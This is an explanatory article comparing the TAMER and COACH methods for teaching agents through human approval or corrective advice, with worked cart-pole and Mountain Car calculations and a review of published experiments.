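# Teaching agents with human reward and corrective advice: TAMER and COACH compared

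## Teaching an agent by judging or correcting what it does

TAMER and COACH are methods for teaching an agent, such as a robot or a game character, through the reactions of a human teacher who watches it act. The teacher does not need to know programming or machine learning. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The teacher signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict that signal and picks the action with the highest prediction. Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans) in 2015. In COACH, the teacher signals that an action should have been larger or smaller, and the agent shifts its behaviour in that direction.

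Both methods are described in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can.

### The cart and the pole

The cart-pole task is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart back and forth. Gymnasium, a software library of practice tasks, includes a version called *Cart Pole* that is simple enough to describe completely.

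At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. Here the state is four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle is changing. The agent then takes an action, which in this version is a push to the left or right, always with the same force. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. One crude policy is to push towards the side the pole is leaning to.

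After each action the program hands out a task reward, a score that the environment computes without any person's involvement. In Cart Pole the task reward is +1 for every time step. The attempt, or episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12° from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the sum of the task rewards from some moment onwards, so an agent that lasts 80 steps earns a return of 80, and nothing above 500 is possible. Many algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

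G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, three rewards of +1 followed by none give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent changes its policy to raise the return, which can take many attempts. In the cart-pole task, for example, a push that tips the pole past recovery still earns its +1. The agent loses reward only later, and must then work out which earlier push was responsible. A teacher makes this problem, called credit assignment, much easier. Knox and Stone point out that an attentive person can foresee where a push will lead and react within moments, so the agent has to search only a short stretch of recent behaviour for what prompted the reaction.

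### Two things a teacher can signal

To see what a teacher might say about a push, it helps to let the force vary. In Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, the same task in a physics simulator, the action is any number from −3 to 3. The sign gives the direction of the push and the size gives its strength in newtons. Suppose the agent's policy is

force = 20 × angle of the pole in radians

and the pole is leaning 0.05 radians (about 3°) to the right. The agent pushes right with 20 × 0.05 = 1 newton. That turns out to be too weak, and the pole goes on falling.

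Human reward, which much of the literature calls evaluative feedback, is a signal of approval or disapproval of what the agent has just done. A teacher might give it by pressing a key for "bad", and a program can record it as +1 or −1. With corrective advice, the teacher tells the agent whether its action should have been larger or smaller, but not by how much, for example by pressing a key for "push harder".

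The two signals carry different information. "Bad" is evidence against a push of 1 newton in that state, but the better push might be 2 newtons to the right, half a newton, or a push to the left. If the teacher is right, "push harder" means the better force is between 1 and 3 newtons, a third of the whole range. It doesn't distinguish 1.2 newtons from 2.8, so the agent has to choose a step size and wait for the teacher's next reaction. If it overshoots, the teacher can answer "push less hard". *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), a paper on learning from corrections, describes relative corrections like these as a compromise between giving the agent rich information and keeping the teacher's task simple.

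Corrective advice has no direct equivalent of approval. A teacher who thinks an action was exactly right can say "good" in TAMER but can only stay silent in COACH, where silence can also mean that the teacher has looked away.

Judging also requires less knowledge than correcting. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a person who evaluates an action doesn't need to know the solution, only whether the action turned out well. For example, someone who sees the cart jerking but can't tell whether the last push was too strong or too weak can still press "bad", but would have to guess at a correction.

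A correction of "harder" can mean lowering the number that represents the push. If the pole leans left and the agent pushes with −1 newton, a harder push is −1.5 newtons. A program that always increased the number in response to "harder" would weaken this push. Keys that mean "more to the right" and "more to the left" avoid the problem, since the first always raises the number and the second always lowers it.

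Corrective advice also depends on what kind of actions the agent can take. In the first version of the task, the actions are discrete. The agent can push left (labelled 0 in the software) or right (labelled 1), always with the same force, so it cannot follow the advice to "push harder". The feedback "bad" works very well here because, with only two actions, disapproving of one implies that the agent should take the other.

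That convenience disappears as the list of actions grows. In Knox and Stone's version of Tetris, an action is the final placement of a falling piece. A program may number the placements, but placement 12 is not "more" than placement 7 in a way a teacher could use. Corrective advice needs an ordered scale, on which "larger" means the same thing throughout and a small step makes a small difference. Continuous actions such as a force, a steering angle or a motor speed usually have such a scale. If an action consists of several such numbers, for instance steering, acceleration and braking, each has its own scale and the teacher can correct it separately.

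Both signals are feedback because they concern an action the agent has already taken. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) contrast feedback with guidance, which tells the agent about actions still to come. They complain that papers sometimes use "feedback" for both evaluation and correction, although the two are "basically different". In the cart example, an agent that treated "push less hard" as disapproval would ignore the direction of the correction, which is most of what the teacher said.

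### Why teach this way

One reason to teach this way is that nobody has to write a reward function, the code that computes the task reward. This saves almost no work for the cart, since "+1 for every step" works well as a reward function. It matters more for robots. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, taught a small wheeled robot to drive around a track using images from its own camera. Learning the same task from a score might have required extra sensors to measure how well the robot was driving, which the teacher could judge by watching.

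A teacher can also want things that the score doesn't measure. The agent gets +1 per step whether the cart stays near the middle of the track or lurches from one end to the other, as long as it stays within bounds. Knox and Stone see it as a benefit of their method that people can teach the behaviour they prefer and change their minds about it later.

The second reason is that trials can be expensive. An agent can drop a simulated pole a million times at little expense, but a real car cannot learn to drive by hitting barriers. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, nine people each trained agents through TAMER, and after two practice runs their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Sarsa(λ), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, reached only about 30 lines per game in the researchers' own attempts, after hundreds of games. TAMER's advantage was speed, as other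 programs that learned without a teacher eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game but needed thousands of games to do so.

Corrective advice had a similar result on the cart-pole task. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues asked ten people to teach a continuous version of the task through D-COACH, the neural-network version of COACH, after about five minutes of practice each. The agents these people taught performed far better than an agent trained for the same time with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.

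Both experiments reported their results in task reward, but the researchers used it only to measure performance. Neither the TAMER agents nor the D-COACH agents learned from it, as both methods are meant to work without it.

Finally, the teacher does not have to be able to do the task. Many people who cannot balance a pole by tapping two keys can still see that it is about to fall. In learning from demonstration, the main alternative, a person performs the task by remote control or with their own body, and the agent learns from the recorded states and actions. That fails when the agent is too hard to operate. Knox and Stone give the examples of a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert to fly, and of robots with more moving parts than simple controls can handle.

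### What came before TAMER

The idea of telling a machine how to behave is much older than TAMER or COACH. Najar and Chetouani trace it to the early years of artificial intelligence, when John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker" that would learn by being told. The first such system actually built played cards and took advice as expressions in the programming language LISP. Later systems accepted rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". Most of them required advice to be written in a programming or scripting language, so most people could not use them.

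Animal training suggested a simpler way to communicate with an agent. In clicker training, the trainer first teaches the animal to associate a click with a treat, then uses the click to mark the exact moment of a good movement. Around 2002, Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues adapted this method to a robot dog, and Bruce Blumberg and colleagues adapted it to a simulated one. A patent on the robot version, *autonomous robot* (European Patent Office, 2006), uses digging as its example. The trainer leads the robot from sitting, through a "hello", to digging, and marks progress with a secondary signal like the click. The trainer gives the primary reward only when the robot has got the whole behaviour right.

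Psychologists call this step-by-step method shaping, a word that appears in the TAMER paper's title. Knox and Stone found the clicker systems hard to build on because neither group had measured performance with an explicit score, and it was unclear whether the technique would extend from a dog's tricks to more complex decision problems.

Other researchers fed human signals into standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Charles Isbell and colleagues did this with Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO that adapted its social behaviour to users' reactions. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal did it with an agent in a simulated kitchen. At each step, the agent received the task reward plus whatever reward the human teacher had just given, and it tried to maximise the discounted sum of this combined reward over time.

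An agent that adds up a teacher's feedback as reward can learn behaviour the teacher doesn't want. Suppose a teacher says "good" (+1) each time the cart rescues a leaning pole, and says nothing while the pole stands still. Over 200 steps, an agent that holds the pole steady scores 0, while an agent that lets it lean and then rescues it every 20 steps scores 10. If the agent maximises its total score, it will learn to keep letting the pole lean. The teacher meant "that was a good push", but the agent treats the praise only as reward to accumulate. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, report that earlier research often ran into such "positive reward cycles" when agents treated human feedback this way.

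TAMER instead treated the teacher's signal as a comment on recent behaviour. Knox and Stone argued that the teacher has already considered the long-term consequences when giving feedback, so the agent can choose the action it predicts the teacher will like best, without adding up future approval. They also left out the task reward, so the teacher alone decided what counted as good behaviour.

### Two methods named COACH

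A different algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, from MacGlashan and colleagues, is also called COACH. It has little in common with the corrective COACH. Its teacher gives positive and negative feedback, as in TAMER, and never says whether an action should have been larger or smaller.

The name "Deep COACH" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to either of two neural-network versions. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues use it as the long form of D-COACH, which learns from corrections. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* uses it for an extension of the MacGlashan method, which learns from approval and disapproval. Both usages persist, so a paper's year doesn't show which one it means. The reliable test is whether the teacher could give corrections or approval and disapproval.

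From here on, COACH on its own always means the corrective method, and the other one is Convergent COACH.

| Name | What the teacher signals | How the agent uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER | Approval or disapproval | Learns to predict the signal and picks the action with the highest prediction |
| COACH | Larger or smaller | Shifts a continuous-action policy in the direction advised |
| D-COACH | Larger or smaller | Does the same with a neural network as the policy |
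| Convergent COACH | Approval or disapproval | Changes the policy directly, making approved actions more likely |

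## Training with reward signals: the TAMER procedure

A TAMER agent learns to predict how its teacher will react. Knox and Stone assume that the teacher has a standard in mind, H(s,a), which is the reward the teacher would give for action a in state s. The agent has no access to H, so it estimates it from the teacher's reactions and uses the estimate, the reward model Ĥ(s,a), to choose its actions. Each reaction serves as a label for something the agent did, so the agent learns Ĥ by supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples.

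### One pass through the loop

At every time step the agent goes through the same routine:

1. It observes the current state s.
2. It computes Ĥ(s,a) for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. It reads the human reward h that the teacher has given since the last time step.
4. If h is not 0, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s,a).
5. It adjusts the reward model slightly to shrink that error.

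Suppose the cart's pole is leaning right, and the reward model predicts 0.3 for pushing left and 0.1 for pushing right, the only two actions. The agent pushes left, which tips the pole further, and the teacher presses "bad", so h = −1. The error is −1 − 0.3 = −1.3. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction for "left" changes by 0.2 × (−1.3) = −0.26, to 0.04. The next time the agent is in this state, it will push right, because 0.1 is now the higher prediction.

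When h = 0, the agent skips steps 4 and 5 because, according to Knox and Stone, a silent teacher may have stopped paying attention, or may have stopped training because the agent already behaves well. If the program treated silence as a score of zero, each silent step would move the predictions towards zero. At a step size of 0.2, ten silent steps in the same state would shrink a prediction of 0.5 to about 0.05, so the agent would lose most of what it had learned after a satisfied teacher stopped giving feedback.

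In both of the 2009 experiments the reward model was linear. The agent describes a state and an action by a list of numbers called features, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results:

Ĥ(s,a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The agent learns by changing the weights. Each weight changes by step size × error × feature, so the weight of an absent feature (0) stays the same. Because similar states share features, one key press changes the predictions for many states, including states the agent has never visited, so the teacher doesn't have to comment on everything. But the teacher can only train behaviour that the features can express, and the designer chooses the features.

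If Ĥ ranks the actions in each state the way H does, the agent picks the same actions it would pick if it knew H exactly, even if the predicted values are inaccurate. For example, after a few dozen reactions and small updates, Ĥ may still predict 0.2 for an action that the teacher would always reward with +1.

### How an agent that always takes the best-looking action still explores

Reinforcement learning agents usually need some deliberate randomness, since an agent that always takes the action it rates highest may never discover a better one. Knox and Stone found that their agents did well without it, and the cart example shows why. The teacher's disapproval pushed the prediction for "left" below the prediction for "right", which was enough to make the agent try something new. If the teacher keeps disapproving of bad actions, the agent tries the alternatives one by one.

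The argument for greedy choice, where the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, depends on the teacher punishing actions. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions in some state, all with a predicted reward of 0. It tries an acceptable one, and the teacher presses "good". That action's prediction is now positive, so the agent will repeat it every time, even if one of the other nine is much better. To see the alternatives, the teacher would have to punish an acceptable action. Knox and Stone concede that greedy choice isn't enough when there are actions the teacher doesn't know about or cannot value. Their algorithm doesn't specify how the agent must choose actions, so a designer can add random ones.

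### Why future approval does not count

TAMER ignores the return because the teacher already considers an action's consequences when giving the signal. For example, if a Tetris teacher gives a placement +1 because it leaves room for a long piece, the +1 already reflects the future benefit. Knox and Stone therefore consider it unnecessary to compute the sum of predicted approval over later steps.

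Mathematically, TAMER is still a close relative of ordinary reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from the error

r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where r is the task reward, Q is the predicted return, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, obtain TAMER's error from this one by writing h for r and Ĥ for Q and setting the discount factor γ to 0, which leaves h − Ĥ(s,a). Researchers call an agent with γ = 0 myopic.

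*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as "reward replacement" because the agent maximises predicted human reward instead of a task reward. The label fairly describes what the agent maximises, but a designer who takes it literally and gives Ĥ to a standard algorithm with a standard discount factor could get behaviour very different from TAMER's.

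For example, suppose a robot stands one step from its goal, and reaching the goal ends the attempt. Its teacher is lenient, so the reward model predicts +0.5 for a step towards the goal and only −0.1 for a step away. If the robot finishes, it collects 0.5. If it steps back and forward forever, it collects −0.1, +0.5, −0.1, +0.5 and so on. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of that series is about 1.84, so the robot keeps stepping back and forward instead of finishing. With γ = 0.5, the sum is only 0.2, so the robot finishes. With γ = 0, it compares only the immediate rewards, 0.5 and −0.1, and also finishes.

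Such loops are a version of the reward cycles that had troubled earlier systems. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) call them "positive circuits" and attribute them to people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward. They also point out a previously unremarked pattern in earlier research. Designers who program a reward function rarely set γ below 0.9, but researchers working with human reward had mostly chosen values between 0.7 and 0.9. The one team that used 0.99 had time steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. All of these researchers had moved towards short-sighted agents, and TAMER went furthest by considering only immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0.

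Short-sightedness isn't always the best choice, though. The same article introduced VI-TAMER, which plans ahead using the learned reward model, and reported the first success at learning from human reward in this far-sighted way. The key was to make the task continuing, so that the agent could still receive reward after reaching the goal. Poole and Lee note that the far-sighted agents coped better when the researchers changed the layout of a simple grid world, presumably because the agents had learned something about where the goal was as well as which move to make in each square. But the teachers' positive bias caused trouble even in continuing tasks when Knox and Stone had the agent update states near its current position more often than distant ones, as they expected more complex problems to require.

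### Matching a late signal to the right action

In the loop above, the teacher's signal arrives just after the action it refers to. That is realistic for Tetris, where Knox and Stone's agents placed less than one piece per second, but not for an agent that acts several times a second. By the time a person has seen a push, judged it and pressed a key, the agent has made two or three more, and a naive program would attach the signal to the latest push.

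Knox and Stone treat the delay as a random quantity. The designer chooses a probability density f(x), which describes how likely the teacher is to react after a delay of x seconds. Suppose a time step began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. Its credit is the area under the density between those two times:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

A step's credit is the probability that the teacher was reacting to that step, assuming each signal refers to exactly one step. The credits of all the steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the assumption will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps. They also set the probability density to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, reasoning that people cannot respond faster than that.

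Their second test task, Mountain Car, shows the calculation at work. A car sits in a valley between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, and the density is uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so every delay in that range is equally likely. The range is 0.4 seconds wide, which makes the height of the density 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. If the teacher presses a key just as a time step ends, the four latest steps get these credits:

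| Time step | Seconds before the signal | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| Second newest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25 |
| Third newest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 |
| Fourth newest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 |

The agent then makes a single update for all four steps. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a reward model with two features (the real one had many more). The first is 1 when the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds momentum, and the second is 1 when it pushes against its motion. The car pushed with its motion in the two older steps and against it in the two newer ones. The teacher, reacting to the older pushes, presses "good", so h = +1. Both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.2.

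Credited features = 0.375 × (1, 0) + 0.375 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) + 0 × (0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25)

Prediction = 0 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0

Error = 1 − 0 = 1

New weights = (0, 0) + 0.2 × 1 × (0.75, 0.25) = (0.15, 0.05)

The agent now predicts 0.15 for pushing with the motion and 0.05 for pushing against it, so it will choose the push the teacher liked. The 0.05 is an error, since the teacher never praised that push, but it doesn't change which push the agent prefers. An agent that gave all the credit to the newest step would have ended up with weights of (0, 0.2) and would push against the motion.

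Suppose the teacher approves of the same sequence a second time. The model now predicts 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the error falls to 0.875 and the weights rise by less than before, to about (0.28, 0.09).

This way of assigning credit relies on the designer's guess about the teacher's delay. If the teacher takes 0.8 seconds to react, the push that prompted the reaction falls outside the window and gets no credit. The pushes after it share all the credit, and the algorithm can't detect the mistake.

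Poole and Lee describe another way to use the credits, which combines all the signals that might refer to an action into one label. An action that receives a credit of 0.375 from one "good" and 0.25 from the next would get the label 0.625, which the agent would learn to predict.

### The experiments of 2009

Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris with nine teachers and on Mountain Car with nineteen. At least a quarter of the teachers in each task could not program. The teachers gave feedback with two keys, one positive and one negative. The researchers told them to aim for the highest possible score but told them nothing about the features or the learning algorithm.

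For Tetris, Knox and Stone set their result beside the published results of programs that learned without a teacher:

| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games needed for the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

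The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost nine thousand times as many lines as TAMER, but it learned nothing in its first 500 games. Policy iteration had a head start because its designers gave it hand-coded weights that could already clear about 30 lines.

Some of TAMER's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Another version of RRL-KBR had reached about 42 lines by the third game, but its creators rejected it because it had lost the skill by the fifth. Knox and Stone report that TAMER agents didn't lose their skill, but their evidence came from an agent that one of the researchers trained. Most of the nine teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further, so their agents had no opportunity to unlearn. The scores also varied a lot by chance. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which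 alone added about 90 lines to the group's average for that game.

For Mountain Car, the researchers ran their own comparison against Sarsa(λ), using the same kind of features. The task reward was −1 per time step, so agents scored higher by reaching the top sooner. The researchers tuned one Sarsa agent to perform as well as possible over its first three episodes and another over its first twenty. On average, the TAMER agents beat the three-episode version throughout. They also beat the twenty-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. The TAMER agents had the best total score over all twenty episodes.

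Results varied widely between teachers. Agents trained by the best five teachers outperformed both versions of Sarsa throughout, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the twenty-episode version. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results, so some of the gap must be luck, but it suggests that the choice of teacher can matter as much as the choice between TAMER and Sarsa. Technical training didn't explain the gap, since the four teachers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. Four people are too few to establish that such a background makes no difference, but their results show that teachers don't need one.

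The published scores exclude each teacher's practice, which was two runs in Tetris and one in Mountain Car. "Good after three games" therefore describes how quickly a new agent learns from someone who has already trained other agents, and a first-time teacher would probably take longer. The scores also exclude the fifty or more rounds of trials used to tune the Sarsa agents, so the comparison doesn't entirely favor TAMER.

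### Deep TAMER

A linear model needs somebody to choose good features. It fails when the agent sees only an image, because a single pixel carries little information about whether a move was good. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling.

The input was the two most recent game screens, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. A teacher cannot give enough feedback in a few minutes to train a large network on inputs of that size, so the researchers trained most of it beforehand. They collected screens from an agent playing at random and used them to train an autoencoder, which consists of one network that compresses an image and another that learns to reconstruct it. The compressing network learned to reduce the two screens to 100 numbers. The researchers then froze it and added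 a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions (do nothing, up, down and bowl). The teacher's feedback trained only this small network.

The other main addition was a replay buffer. The original TAMER uses each signal once and discards it, while Deep TAMER stores every signal with the states and actions it might refer to. It updates the network once when a signal arrives, and also every ten time steps with examples from the buffer. The teachers gave a signal about once every 25 time steps, so in 100 steps the network received about four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback.

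Deep TAMER also uses the credits differently. In the Mountain Car example, TAMER asked the credited mixture of four pushes to predict +1. Deep TAMER asks each push separately to predict +1 and uses the credit as a weight on its squared error:

loss = credit × (Ĥ(s,a) − h)²

Warnell and colleagues suggest that this comes closer to what teachers mean, since people react to particular actions. But the toy example shows a drawback. If the teacher praised the same four pushes over and over, TAMER's two weights would settle at 1.2 and 0.4, which is the right order. Under Deep TAMER's loss both would end up at 1, because every push that gets any credit has the same target. The agent would then need the teacher's other reactions to tell the two pushes apart. This may matter little in a real session, where the sequences vary.

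In the Bowling study, nine people each played two games, practised teaching for 10 minutes, and then taught a fresh Deep TAMER agent for 15 minutes. Another nine did the same with the original, linear TAMER, whose agents failed to learn anything useful. The Deep TAMER agents overtook their teachers' average score after about 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their teachers, and the other three played about as well. Reinforcement learning systems of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training.

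Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, take this as confirmation that a teacher's own skill doesn't limit the agent's. The study supports that, but it measured each teacher's skill by their average score over just two games of Bowling, played before the training began. Beating a beginner's score is a modest achievement. The comparison with the professional tester is more impressive, but it rests on one game, which suits the method because a person can see after every throw how many pins have fallen.

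Warnell and colleagues spread each signal evenly over the actions of roughly the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds. This worked better than a gamma distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds and then falls away, because the teachers tended to wait for the pins to fall before reacting. Their signals therefore came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The even spread gives that period about half of the credit, while the gamma distribution gives it less than 1% and assigns most of the credit to moments when the ball was already rolling and the agent had nothing left to decide.

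Deep TAMER was an early demonstration, and later work has exposed its limits. Poole and Lee report that it struggled in more complex 3D environments. They also report that the original TAMER tends to forget and to generalise badly when it receives different feedback in similar states. This can easily happen, because teachers may raise their standards as the agent improves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) respond to that problem by comparing scores that a teacher gave within a few seconds of each other, instead of treating each score as a fixed target. Other successors add a task reward to the teacher's signal.

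### Behaviour the teacher cannot judge in time

Knox and Stone list two situations in which a teacher cannot judge an action within moments, and leave them to future research. In the first, the teacher cannot see the behaviour, for instance when a robot's arm blocks the teacher's view of its gripper. In the second, the outcome comes late. Someone teaching a machine to water plants cannot tell from one watering whether the amount was right, and by the time the leaves turn yellow the machine has watered many times.

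A wider window helps only up to a point. Bowling runs at about 20 time steps per second, so a 3.8-second window covers 76 steps, and each step gets little more than 1% of the credit. The agent can still learn, but it needs hundreds of signals to separate the actions that matter, which recur in the window, from the irrelevant ones, which vary. Warnell and colleagues collected about a thousand signals in each 15-minute session. Stretching the window to an hour would bring back the credit assignment problem that the teacher was supposed to ease.

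*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) does not use a probability density for the delay. Teachers rate the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, so there is always a current rating, and the program shifts each rating back in time by a fixed delay. The researchers tried the tasks themselves and settled on 2 seconds for a bowling game and 1 second for two navigation games. This method is simpler, but it assumes that everyone takes equally long to react.

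### Continuous actions

The second step of TAMER's loop computes a prediction for every available action. This is fast with two pushes or four joystick moves, but impossible for a force between −3 and 3 newtons, which has infinitely many possible values. A designer can try a limited set of values, but the set grows quickly with the number of controls. Twenty values for one control require 20 predictions per time step, and twenty values for each of three controls, such as steering, acceleration and braking, require 8,000. Using fewer values reduces the computation but rules out fine control.

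The usual solution is an actor-critic method, which uses two learned functions. The critic is the reward model and predicts the human reward for any state and action. The actor is a policy that takes the state and outputs an action directly, so the agent does not have to search for one. After each update of the critic, the program adjusts the actor so that the critic predicts a slightly higher reward for the actor's action.

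For instance, suppose that in some state the critic predicts a reward of 1 − (a − 2)² for a force of a newtons. The prediction is highest at 2 newtons, but the actor currently outputs 1. The slope of the prediction there is −2 × (1 − 2) = 2, so a slightly larger force would raise the predicted reward. With a step size of 0.1, the actor's output moves to 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 newtons. With more steps, it approaches 2.

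The weak point is estimating the slope, because "bad" doesn't show which direction is better. If the agent has always pushed with about 1 newton in this state, the critic can only estimate the slope from what the model has learned in other states. The agent must vary its force, by chance or by design, before the teacher's judgements can show whether more or less force is better.

Vien, Ertel and Chung (2013) presented an extension of this kind, ACTAMER, in *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces*. People used it to successfully train agents on versions of Mountain Car and cart-pole with continuous states and actions. Both are small problems in which each action is a single number.

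Zhang and colleagues later built a continuous version of Deep TAMER on the same principle to compare with their own method, GUIDE. They tested both with 50 adults who had no previous training in the tasks or the algorithms. Each adult taught agents to play three games from images, for up to 10 minutes per game. In the bowling game, where each action consisted of three numbers, continuous Deep TAMER did about as well as GUIDE. In the two harder games, finding a treasure in a maze and catching a fleeing opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher on average across all 50 teachers.

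That gap is hard to attribute to continuous actions, because GUIDE differed in other respects. Its teachers gave graded ratings, while the Deep TAMER teachers pressed buttons. It also received the game's own reward as well as the teacher's, and it took future reward into account. Any of these could have made the difference in a maze, where a good move may bring no visible benefit for several seconds. The study does show that an actor-critic version of TAMER can handle three-number actions with untrained teachers when the task is simple. The researchers ran the games on the software platform CREW, which includes their implementation of this version.

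## Training with corrective advice: the COACH procedure

In COACH, the teacher tells the agent whether a larger or smaller action would have been better, which the actor-critic versions of TAMER have to estimate. The agent doesn't need to predict a reward for every possible action or vary its actions at random to find the better direction. But the advice doesn't give the size of the change, so much of the COACH algorithm deals with choosing it.

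### One correction, step by step

A COACH agent describes each state by a list of features, f, and keeps two sets of weights for them, θ and ψ. The policy, π(s) = fᵀθ, is a weighted sum of the features, like TAMER's linear reward model, but its output is the action itself, such as a force in newtons. The advice model, H(s) = fᵀψ, predicts the teacher's advice in that state. A value near +1 means the teacher will probably advise increasing the action, and a value near −1 means they will probably advise decreasing it.

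At every time step the agent does the following:

1. It observes the state and takes the action π(s).
2. It reads the teacher's signal h, which is +1 for "increase", −1 for "decrease" and 0 for silence. If h is 0, it skips the remaining steps.
3. It updates the advice model by adding β(h − H)f to the weights ψ, where β is a fixed learning rate.
4. It computes a step size from the updated advice model, α = |H| + c, where c is a small constant.
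5. It changes the policy by adding α·h·e·f to the weights θ.

If an action consists of several numbers, each has its own h, H and weights.

Step 5 is supervised learning with an assumed error. Supervised learning needs the difference between the right action and the action taken, but the teacher indicates only whether that difference is positive or negative. Celemin, Ruiz-del-Solar and Kober (2018), in *A fast hybrid reinforcement learning framework with human corrective feedback*, therefore set the error to h·e, where h is the sign the teacher gives and e is a magnitude the designer chooses before training.

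Published versions of COACH differ on the constant c. The 2018 article uses |H| alone, while *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice* (Celemin, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) adds 0.05 to it. The steps above include c, and the following example sets it to 0.1.

### A worked example

Suppose the cart's pole is leaning right and the agent pushes right with 1 newton, when about 1.75 newtons would be best. The only feature has the value 1, so the weight θ equals the force. The settings are β = 0.3 and e = 0.5, and H starts at 0.

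The teacher presses "more to the right", so h = +1. The advice model moves to 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3. The step size is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the force rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.20 newtons. The teacher presses the same key twice more, sees that the push has become slightly too strong, and presses "more to the left" once:

| Signal | H after the update | Step size α | Change in force | New force |
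| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increase | 0.300 | 0.400 | +0.200 | 1.200 |
| Increase | 0.510 | 0.610 | +0.305 | 1.505 |
| Increase | 0.657 | 0.757 | +0.379 | 1.884 |
| Decrease | 0.160 | 0.260 | −0.130 | 1.754 |

The steps grow while the advice stays the same and shrink when it reverses. The idea is that a teacher who keeps pressing the same key is probably still far from satisfied, while one who switches between keys is fine-tuning. Because H depends on the state, the agent can take large steps in one situation and small ones in another during the same session.

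If the teacher kept pressing "increase", H would approach 1 and each press would add almost 0.55 newtons. If the teacher kept alternating between "increase" and "decrease", H would end up alternating between about +0.18 and −0.18, and each step would be about 0.14 newtons. The largest steps are about four times the size of the smallest sustained ones. A smaller β would allow finer adjustments, but the steps would take longer to grow.

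The constant c matters most when a teacher changes direction after a long run of identical advice. Suppose H has reached 1 and the teacher presses "decrease" three times. H falls to 0.4, −0.02 and then −0.314, so the force drops by 0.25, 0.06 and 0.21 newtons. The second press has little effect because H is close to zero. Without the constant, that press would change the force by only 0.01 newtons, and the teacher might conclude that the key had stopped working.

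The order of steps 3 and 4 also matters. If the program read the step size before updating H, the first correction would move the force by only 0.05 newtons, and without the constant it would have no effect.

### Choosing the error magnitude

The error magnitude e roughly limits how much one key press can change the force. In the example, the change is at most 1.1 × e because H never exceeds 1.

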